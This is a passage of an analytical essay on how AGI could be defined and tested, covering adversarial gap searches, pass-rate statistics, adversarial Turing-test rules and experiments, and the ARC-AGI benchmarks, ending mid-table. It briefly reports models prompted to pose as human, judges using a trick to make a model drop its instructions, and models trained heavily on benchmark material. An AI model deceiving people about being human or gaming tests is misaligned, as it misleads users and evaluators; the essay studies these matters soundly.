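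Refuting a claim that a machine meets this definition can be cheap. ARC Prize paid testers of its ARC-AGI-3 games $115 per 90-minute session, or roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At that price, ten people can try a task for about $128. Someone looking for a counterexample can reduce the cost by giving every task to the machine first and paying people to try only the ones it fails.

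Those people are necessary because a machine's failure is a gap only if the reference human succeeds. Kamradt told Scientific American that the average human can do ARC Prize's tasks, but also that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, in a trial with 400 people. Between two and ten people attempted each task in that version, and ARC Prize kept a task if at least two of them solved it. A task could therefore count as one that humans can do even if eight out of ten people failed it. A machine that fails such a task has a gap if the reference human is "at least some ordinary people", but not if it is a typical adult. By the latter standard, a machine that scored 70% would be ahead of the average person.

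A refutation also applies only to the version that failed. Developers can train the next version on the task it failed, and searchers then have to look for another.

*The Relativity of AGI* applies Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, to conclude that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether a description of that system describes an AGI. This includes a program that a system might run on itself. People can still find strong evidence about a particular system, or refute the claim that it is AGI by identifying one task that people can do and it cannot.

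### What 300 passes are worth

Although passes cannot prove that a system has no gaps, they can limit how common the gaps are. Suppose a searcher draws tasks at random from some source, and the system would fail a share ε (epsilon) of them. The chance that it passes *n* independent attempts in a row is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is 1% and *n* is 300, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A system that failed 1% or more of such tasks would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. If a system did so, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

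| Attempts, all passed | Upper limit on failure rate, 95% confidence | Chance of this record if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 3 in 10 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many attempts, and the limit never reaches zero, which is what the definition requires.

The limit also applies only to tasks chosen the way that searcher chooses them. If a physicist sets 300 physics problems and the system solves them all, we learn very little about how it would do on tasks set by a nursery teacher, who might find one it fails on the third try. The attempts must be independent as well, so 300 variations on one crossword clue are closer to one attempt than to 300.

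A searcher who adapts is more likely to find a gap, but is no longer drawing tasks at random from a fixed source. So if the search finds no gap, the formula no longer gives a failure rate.

*AI GameStore* (2026) proposes testing machines on a representative random sample of the "Multiverse of Human Games", meaning all the games that people could design for other people to enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. A machine would learn the sampled games, and testers would compare it with a typical human player who had the same amount of play. Because the paper defines what is being sampled, 300 passes would have a clear meaning, but only for games. A rare kind of game that the machine always failed might also never turn up in the sample.

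*The Relativity of AGI* goes further and concludes that no finite record can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible distribution of tasks. It compares a source that never produces a certain bad task with one that produces it with probability ε. The two look identical until the bad task comes up. For any fixed ε, though, the chance of missing it shrinks quickly as the number of attempts, *n*, grows. The practical difficulty is with gaps that are much rarer than one in *n* or that the chosen source never produces.

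### Seferis's adversarial game

*How to benchmark AGI*, a 2024 workshop paper by Seferis, turns the search into a contest called the Adversarial Game. Seferis argues that the game is "complete", meaning that a system is AGI if and only if it can consistently win against human players, and that earlier attempts to define AGI are special cases of the game. The second claim is plausible for a fixed exam, which resembles a game in which the human side has to announce all its moves in advance.

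Making the test a contest gives the human side a clear incentive to find weaknesses. It also produces countable results, and Seferis argues that, under some standard assumptions, a system's performance in the game is easy to measure. The table above applies to these results, with games in place of tasks.

The standard then depends on how "consistently" is defined. A system that wins 99 games in 100 might qualify even though its opponents may have found a real gap in the game it lost. Consistent victory is therefore a weaker standard than having no gaps, but a more practical one. A system that always beats casual players may also lose to people who have spent a year studying its mistakes, so anyone reporting a result should state who played, how much practice they had and what they could win.

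### Hard cases

If *T* contains everything people do, a program without a body fails because it cannot do things like tie a shoelace. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skills because it aims to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A practical way to draw the line is to give the machine and the person the same equipment. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the subject is either a machine or a skilled professional, and each gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video calls. A judge designs several days of work, which can include anything a person can do through that computer, such as learning a job from a colleague on a call, but not physical tasks such as fixing a sink.

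Some tasks require being human, such as being somebody's sister or truthfully describing one's own childhood, so a machine cannot do them. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) argues that anything with human-level AI in a meaningful sense would have to be human, or very close to it, in its physical, mental and social circumstances. If so, people looking for a task the machine cannot do will always find one, and the definition becomes useless. The obvious remedy is to permit only tasks that a judge can mark without knowing who did them. Writing a moving eulogy from a family's notes would qualify, but delivering it as the dead man's brother would not. Conversation tests in which a machine has to pass for a person need a different rule, because the task itself is to pretend to be human.

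Many trick questions fool people too, and a task that the reference human fails does not count as a gap. Others fool only machines, such as a question about a picture with faint noise that a person would not notice. These are real gaps, even if they seem unfair, provided that both sides received the same information. "What have I got in my pocket?" does not reveal a gap, because neither side has the information needed to answer it. Searchers can tell these cases apart by trying their questions on people who do not already know the trick.

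Whether the definition counts tasks that only a few people can do, such as composing a symphony, depends on the reference human, *H*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports two thresholds from Legg. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and he gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and he expects it three to six years later. Changing *H* alone can therefore move the forecast date by years.

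The definition also has to specify which tools the reference human can use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that better technology and education make people more capable, so the standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the work. The paper avoids this problem by placing AGI at roughly the median performance of individual humans today.

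**One trivial failure.** A system might design new drugs and run a law firm but be unable to work out which way a paper windmill will turn. Under this definition it would not be AGI, which many people would find absurd. A person who cannot recognise faces is still generally intelligent. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman similarly told Hassabis that people have obvious limits too, and that experts who quickly take a system's achievements for granted might seize on one flaw.

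The argument for a strict definition is that a silly failure may be a symptom of a larger weakness. ARC Prize took o3's failures on very easy tasks as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. The windmill failure might likewise mean that the system cannot picture moving objects, in which case searchers should soon find related failures with gears, knots and doors. If they find nothing else after a long search, the failure is probably an oddity. Either way, the label "not AGI" would be a poor guide to how much this system could do or how much harm it could cause, and a government preparing for powerful AI should not wait until the windmill failure is fixed.

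### Objections and replies

No search can prove that a system has no gaps, so critics can object that the adversarial definition is useless in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI is neither practical nor useful if nobody can assess it. But people often act on general claims they can't prove. Engineers can't show that a bridge will survive every possible load, so they test it to a stated margin and open it to traffic. The objection is correct unless the adversarial definition also comes with a stated margin.

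The complaint that an adversarial definition lets people move the goalposts forever is harder to answer. Hernandez Orallo's *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* describes a "challenge-solve-and-replace" cycle, in which AI researchers rush to replace a benchmark with a harder one once machines match human performance on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It* predicts that machines will keep making mistakes, and that people will cite these as proof that the machines are not really intelligent.

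Defenders of this definition can reply that the standard is always "no gaps", and that each new test is only another attempt to find one. ARC Prize describes its series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Declining to call Astra AGI was consistent with that statement. The standard does change if someone alters the permitted tasks, the reference human or the conditions after seeing what a system can do. For example, someone searching for gaps might always have accepted typical adults as the reference, then demand a proof worthy of a great mathematician once the machine matches them. Such changes are easy to spot if all three choices are published beforehand.

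Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to Legg's formulation, which requires AGI to outdo a typical person at "virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can ordinarily do. Marcus calls it a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goalposts from what the two men had discussed publicly the year before. The word "virtually" alone makes a big difference because it allows some gaps, which replaces the minimum rule with a required share of tasks.

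Goldfeder and colleagues also object that any definition limited to human tasks leaves out useful things that machines can do and people cannot. Kamradt (2025), in *Measuring AGI*, treats tasks beyond human ability as outside the scope of ARC Prize's tests. He told Scientific American that he does not need a test to show that AI is smarter than he is, because he already knows that o3 does many things better. He wants to measure the human ability to generalise that it lacks. This is a fair reason to leave superhuman tasks out of a definition of AGI. But under such a definition, two systems can both fail to be AGI because they have gaps, even if one is a toy and the other can outperform every living chemist.

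Finally, the verdict depends on the searchers' skill and budget. A company could hire twenty friendly testers for an afternoon and announce that they had found nothing. This objection affects only the evidence, since a gap exists whether or not anyone finds it, but people have only the evidence to judge by. It would help to offer a prize for each gap, recruit searchers from many occupations, include the system's critics and publish what everyone tried. The verdict would still depend on the quality of the search, and as gaps become rarer, it will be harder to tell a system that has none from one that was poorly searched.

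### Stopping rules

Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would begin with a comprehensive set of tests and, once a system had passed them, "take an adversarial approach" and look for examples that people can do and it cannot. By December 2025 he had added a stopping rule. According to The Decoder, the system would qualify if teams of people with full access to it searched for months and found no weak point. Full access makes the search much stronger, because people who can inspect the training data can look for what it leaves out.

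Hassabis would test a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do, then give a few hundred of the world's top experts "a month or two" to find an obvious flaw. If they found none, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general. He would also look for outstanding achievements, such as deriving relativity from what physicists knew in 1900.

A few hundred experts is a sensible number by the earlier arithmetic, applied to experts instead of tasks. If one in 100 such experts would find a flaw, the chance that 300 of them all miss it is about 5%, assuming they work independently. If only one in 1,000 would find it, the chance is 74%. The word "obvious" is less satisfactory, because someone must decide afterwards which flaws are bad enough.

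A complete rule might look like this:

1. The organisers publish the permitted tasks, the reference human and the conditions. The developer gives them a copy of the system and makes no further changes to it.
2. Three hundred searchers from many occupations have full access for eight weeks and earn a prize for every confirmed gap.
3. A task is a gap if at least eight of ten typical adults succeed at it and the system fails at least three of four attempts.
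4. Judges whom neither the developer nor the searchers have chosen settle disputes.
5. If the judges have confirmed no gap after eight weeks, the organisers declare that the system is AGI under this rule, and later discoveries do not reverse the declaration.

Every number here is arbitrary, and different ones could change the verdict. Step 1 matters because otherwise the developer could repair each gap during the search, using the searchers' work as training material. The repeated attempts in step 3 keep an occasional slip from counting as a lack of ability. Step 5 is necessary for settling a forecast or a contract, but it means everyone agrees to keep the rule's answer even if it is wrong. If someone finds a gap two years later, the system still counts as AGI under the rule, even though it never met the exact definition.

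New models also arrive quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and that ARC Prize was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. A search lasting several months could easily end after the developer had replaced the system.

One answer is to search on a fixed schedule. *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event* proposed a yearly event, and its organisers listed repeated rounds of adversarial questions from the public among the ideas to consider. A yearly round would let people compare systems under the same rules and give searchers time to prepare. But it would make the recorded date less precise, since a system finished in February might have to wait until the following January to be tested.

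## Adversarial Turing tests

In an *adversarial Turing test*, judges look for gaps in a machine's abilities by conversing with it. They try their best to expose the machine, while the human participants try to prove that they are human. Forecasters have used such tests as criteria for when AGI has arrived.

Alan Turing introduced the basic game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the version he began with, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden people, a woman and a man told to impersonate her. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. In the usual modern version, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person.

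Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting the answer right after five minutes. This figure was only a prediction about the machines of that time, as *Who are you?* points out, but people often treat it as the pass mark.

### Why a short chat is weak evidence

A judge can ask only a few questions in a short chat. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used five-minute games in which a typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. If each question had a 1 in 50 chance of exposing a machine, four questions would expose it about 8% of the time. At the pace of a longer experiment by the same researchers, a judge could ask about 88 questions in two hours, which would expose the machine 83% of the time.

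Untrained judges also tend to ask unhelpful questions. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges chose ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, over a real person 23% of the time. Participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, did so 27% of the time. Turing's prediction for 2000 amounts to a rate of 30%, which ELIZA nearly reached because of who was judging. Some judges picked ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

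Other tests have been even shorter. In the online game "Human or Not?", which more than 1.5 million people played, each chat lasted two minutes, according to a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). The paper also criticises all previous work for assuming an "average" judge. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) concludes that passing this kind of test shows only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version in which the humans do not perform well.

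### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, noted that Turing had left open how long the questioning should last and how sophisticated the judges should be. The two men therefore agreed on their own rules:

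1. A committee of three appoints the judges and the human participants. Kurzweil and Kapor each take one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.
2. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text, for two hours apiece. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials.
3. The judges must not know the human participants, and every candidate may invent a life history.
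4. Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three humans.

This is close to a test of whether the judges can tell the computer from the humans at all. If they cannot, and each judge ranks the candidates at random and labels the lowest one a machine, the computer passes a trial 9 times in 16 (56%). This is above half because tied medians count in the computer's favour.

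The rules do not specify how many trials the computer must win. A computer that no judge could distinguish from a human would pass 92% of the time if one win in three is enough, but only 18% of the time if it must win all three. The rules also don't require the judges to know anything about AI, though Kapor's representative on the committee would have good reason to ask for judges who do.

Kurzweil rejected a 2014 claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. He posted a transcript to show the chatbot's failings, and he expected many more dubious claims before a machine really passed.

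### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

Matthew Barnett made the conditions more demanding in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Each adjective in the title has a definition:

- **Long** means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed** means that all the judges and all the human participants have an expert-level understanding of current AI and the ways it fails.
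- **Adversarial** means that the judges make a good-faith attempt to expose the AI and the human participants make a good-faith attempt to show that they are human.

The judges and the human participants are on the same side, and they lose if the AI passes. The human participants need expertise to help the judges. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot can copy slang will offer something harder to imitate as proof that they are human. The test can use speech or images as well as text, as long as the participants can communicate in natural language.

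The Manifold prediction market *In what year will we have AGI?* describes Barnett's test as even stricter than the wager. The test's requirements for the people involved are stricter, but its pass mark is more lenient. An AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

With five humans, 20% is one person. A judge therefore counts in the AI's favour unless they rank it last of the six. If the judges have no idea which participant is the AI and rank at random, it is equally likely to land in any of the six places, so it beats at least one human in

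$$\frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

of rankings. Barnett's rule asks for only 50%.

The gap between 83% and 50% means that an AI can often pass even when judges can detect it. With ten judges who rank independently, an AI that they cannot distinguish from a human passes 99.8% of the time. If each judge instead has a 50% chance of ranking the AI last, three times the rate expected from guessing, it still passes 62% of the time. With the wager's three judges and three humans, an indistinguishable AI would pass Barnett's rule 84% of the time, compared with 56% under the wager's own rule.

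There is a case for the lower bar. Some people are less convincing in conversation than others, so an AI that does about as well as the least convincing of five experts is still within the human range.

A vote among judges fits the adversarial definition less well, because a single gap is no longer enough to fail the AI. Since every judge's vote counts equally regardless of skill, four judges out of ten could each discover a real inability and the AI would still pass if the other six missed it.

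### Samotsvety's stronger version

Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, based its definition of AGI on a Metaculus question. By this definition, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against "a top-5% human who has access to experts on ...". A top-5% human answers a range of general and specialised questions better than 95% of the population.

Access to experts makes the reference human much more capable. If a judge asked about a contract and then about an unusual rash, the human could consult a lawyer and a doctor. The machine has to compete with something closer to the combined knowledge of many people than to one person's.

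Samotsvety also requires half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a third of the human participants. If there are *n* humans and the AI must outrank *k* of them, a judge who ranks at random will favour it with probability (*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1). The two rules compare as follows:

| Human participants | Random rankings that favour the AI, Barnett's rule | Random rankings that favour the AI, Samotsvety's rule |
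|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 82% | 64% |

Both rules require the AI to succeed with 50% of the judges, so when it is compared with several humans, both are easier to pass than a test of indistinguishability, though Samotsvety's is usually the harder of the two. With only one human, the rules are equally strict, and the AI has to seem more human than a real person to half the judges. Anyone reporting a pass under either rule should therefore say how many humans the AI was compared with.

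The definitions also differ in which date counts: Samotsvety's uses the date when a capable system exists, while Barnett's question resolves on the date when a credible document reports a successful test. Samotsvety's written definition sets no minimum length and doesn't require expert judges, but the group told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition to avoid awkward edge cases. It also warned that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable.

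### What experiments have found

Jones and Bergen's experiment, first published in 2025, is the best-known evidence that language models can pass a Turing test. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human being judged. The judge chatted with a human and an AI at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human.

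Some of the models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and supplied useful facts such as recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Over 1,023 games, judges chose the AI as the human this often:

| AI | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
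| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% |

A score of 73% is odd in a test of indistinguishability, since it means the judges were systematically wrong. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each participant with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. A judge who had learned this could have been right 73% of the time by identifying whichever participant seemed less human as the person. People who practise with feedback might do much better than people who play a few games without it.

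To check whether five minutes was too short, the researchers ran 396 more games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which judges chose as the human 59% of the time. LLaMa scored 56% again and ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time helped judges recognise ELIZA but not the language models.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit. They expected GPT-5.2 to struggle in Finnish because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 final verdicts were correct and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked themselves uncertain.

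These games were less thorough than their length suggests. Everyone acted as judge and respondent at the same time, and the typical judge asked only five questions. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length. They counted the result as a pass because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, but with only 36 verdicts, the data would also fit judges who are right nearly two-thirds of the time. This criterion is easier to meet with fewer judges, which is a flaw in a test meant to be demanding.

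The result here also depends on the pass rule. With one human per game, Barnett's rule would require 18 of the 36 judges to choose the AI. Sixteen chose it with some confidence, so the verdict would depend on the three who were uncertain. Among the San Diego students, LLaMa passed by the researchers' statistical criterion, but only 45% of judges chose it, short of Barnett's 50%.

| Barnett's condition | Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | Segersven and Henttonen |
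|---|---|---|---|
| At least two hours | No | No | No, 100 minutes at most |
| Judges expert in AI's failures | No | No | No |
| Human participants expert in them | No | No | No |
| All humans try to make the AI fail | Partly, with no prize for success | Partly, with no prize for success | Partly, with no prize for success |
| Half the judges favour the AI | Yes, for GPT-4.5 with persona | Yes, for GPT-5 with persona | Depends on the uncertain judges |

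No published experiment appears to have met all five conditions. Jones and Bergen list longer tests, expert judges, prizes and practice as work still to do.

There are reasons to think expert judges would do better. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 rounds and were right in only two, because the colloquial writer was usually the model. An expert would know that models can write this way. In San Diego and on Prolific, the most accurate judges were those who said something strange or used a known trick for making a model drop its instructions, but few tried either. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) found that even simple AI judges were better than people at telling AI responses from human ones, so there were detectable differences that people missed.

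However, people in Jones and Bergen's experiment who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no more accurate. This suggests that we shouldn't assume any interested person is informed, though using a chatbot every day is very different from studying how it fails.

Models did worse in two other studies, whose results are harder to interpret. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, tested GPT-4 without a time limit, and only one participant mistook it for the human. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, so Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain why models passed elsewhere. The 15-minute result for GPT-5 makes this less likely to be the full explanation, and the use of an older model or a different prompt may have mattered more. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, collected 2,968 judgments of spoken dialogues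 and found that none of nine speech systems passed. Barnett's rules allow any medium, so an organiser who wanted an AI to pass could choose text.

### Does passing imply generality?

The idea that conversation can reveal general intelligence is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Descartes, who called reason a "universal instrument" and thought that no machine could have enough specialised parts to act in every situation as people do. A modern version of the argument goes like this:

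1. Nearly anything that people do with their minds can come up in conversation.
2. Judges choose their questions as they go, so developers cannot train the machine on a known list.
3. If the machine lacked an ability that the human participants have, informed judges with enough time would probably notice.
4. A machine that passes therefore probably has few gaps of this kind.

A reader of *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the second step in terms of schooling, saying that Turing abolished the curriculum, so nobody can teach to the test, and replaced the pass mark with a human who takes the test at the same time.

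The first step is true only of tasks short enough to fit in the conversation. Two hours is enough time to discuss how to run a month-long project, but not to run it. On Richard Ngo's scale, passing a two-hour test would at most be evidence of a two-hour AGI.

A less obvious weakness of the third step is that a machine can hide its gaps. If a judge sets a geometry problem, the machine can reply that it was always hopeless at maths, as many real people would. This excuse may hide a real gap and may even make the machine more convincing. Samotsvety's version makes this harder, because a well-informed person with a mathematician on call has no such excuse. Barnett's human participants can also help by attempting whatever the judges ask, so that a machine that keeps making excuses stands out.

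*The flawed Turing test* argues that the first machines to pass will be those designed to pass rather than to be intelligent. The persona prompt supports this objection, because it raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the model's underlying abilities. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models". Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well AI systems imitated people and how well they did on conventional measures of performance.

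Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone cannot explain a pass in the three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than at least half the real people it competes against. This is a good answer to the charge that any plausible chatbot could pass, but it does not show that a machine that seems human can do what humans do. They also suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

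A longer test with better judges would weaken the objection. Slang can help a machine get through five minutes of small talk, but it won't help the machine learn a card game the judge has just invented and then play it well for half an hour. *The flawed Turing test* accepts that the problem shrinks as the test gets longer and more complicated. The weak results on imitation therefore count heavily against the tests researchers have run, but less heavily against the one Barnett described.

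A machine can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. One is that it is too good. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges were unusually accurate when they chose a participant as human for not knowing something, and a model that instantly and correctly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it was a machine. Jones and Bergen also note that a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. A system trained never to claim to be human therefore could not pass, however capable it was.

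The cognitive scientist Robert French, in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that the Turing test is too hard and too centred on humans to measure general machine intelligence. He thinks that only a physical, social and behavioural copy of a person could pass it. Recent results count against this for short tests with untrained judges, but French may yet be right about tests with expert judges. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. It is hard to say whether this shows a gap in ability or only that the model had never climbed, but it would not stop the model from planning an expedition.

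For these reasons, passing cannot be a requirement for AGI. The Manifold market nevertheless treats a pass in Barnett's test as necessary but not sufficient. A pass is indeed insufficient, since a two-hour conversation leaves out so much. But making it necessary would exclude a system that could do all the intellectual work people do but would not pretend to be human.

Organisers could correct for some of this by asking each judge to record how they identified the machine. If a judge wrote that the machine lost track of a story that the human participants followed easily, other people could check whether this was a real gap in ability. If the machine answered too quickly, knew too much or said that it was an AI, it would have failed the test without revealing such a gap.

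## The ARC-AGI tests as a running search for gaps

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests consist entirely of puzzles with checkable answers, so a machine cannot fail them merely by seeming inhuman, as it can in a conversation test. The test designers at the ARC Prize Foundation continually search for tasks that ordinary people can do and current AI cannot. They publish these tasks as a test and build a new version when AI catches up. ARC Prize (2025) describes the aim as completely closing the gap between what is easy for humans and what is hard for AI.

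### Puzzles on coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, uses coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and gets two attempts to draw the whole output.

One of the public training puzzles includes this pair, shown here with digits for colours and dots for empty cells:

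```
Input      Output

4 . 4      4 . 4 . . . 4 . 4
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. 4 .      . 4 . . . . . 4 .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . 4 . 4 . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . 4 . . . .
```

The input has coloured cells in its two top corners and in the middle of its bottom row. If we divide the output into nine blocks, the same three positions each contain a copy of the whole input, and the other six blocks are empty. The rule is therefore to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the input. Someone who first guessed that the rule was to enlarge each cell, or to fill the output with nine copies, could reject both ideas from this pair. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid:

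```
Input      Output

7 . 7      7 . 7 . . . 7 . 7
7 . 7      7 . 7 . . . 7 . 7
7 7 .      7 7 . . . . 7 7 .
           7 . 7 . . . 7 . 7
           7 . 7 . . . 7 . 7
           7 7 . . . . 7 7 .
           7 . 7 7 . 7 . . .
           7 . 7 7 . 7 . . .
           7 7 . 7 7 . . . .
```

The puzzles require no language or general knowledge, only ideas about objects, numbers and shapes that children usually have by the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. Only two people attempted the original private puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one.

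Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years. ARC Prize reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes other methods that did better. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won a 2020 contest with about 20%, and a 2024 entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's own examples during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

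The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that AI progress had created a need for finer measurements of more complex reasoning. The new puzzles had the same format but could combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver had to infer. People took about five minutes on each, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. By the end of 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both versions as effectively saturated by March 2026. Progress was slower in the foundation's own contest, where systems must run offline on limited hardware, but Faisal reports that the winning score there rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

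Some of this progress probably came from preparation for the test. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model had evidently learned from a lot of ARC material. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could go much further by having a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. ARC Prize could not tell whether any developer had prepared deliberately, or how much preparation had helped.

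### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, then use them to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen.

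The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes are no advantage. They contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Random moves sometimes complete the first level of each game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make sure that nobody could win the later levels by luck, the designers had a program play them at random for up to a million moves.

They also changed how much they made public. Twenty-five games are a public demonstration, 55 are kept private for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are kept private for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so that practising on the public set helps less.

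### Human testers and the scoring formula

The foundation tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. There, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates, with a median of 7.4 minutes per attempt. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level the first time they played. ARC-AGI-2 also required at least two people to succeed. Many games had six or more successful players, but a game that only one person in ten could finish would still have about a 26% chance of passing this check.

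The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When there are two middle values, the foundation uses the higher one, which is slightly generous to the machine. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

An action is a move in the game, and thinking doesn't count. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions to penalise wasteful play, and limits it to 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot inflate the result. It stops the AI at five times the human median number of actions, when completing the level would earn only 4%.

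Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the levels' weights rise from 1 to 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total. An AI that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people on each scores 25%. The final score is the average over all the games, so in this respect ARC-AGI-3 is an average-score test, even though its designers use it to look for gaps.

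ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the opening results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, whereas the AI figure comes from the formula above. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score because it was defending its own model's low score. Still, the rules would lead us to expect a human score well below 100%, because people who give up on a level get nothing for it, and many who complete one use more actions than the baseline.

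### From below 1% to 99.9%

The four models that the foundation tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Official results then rose as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
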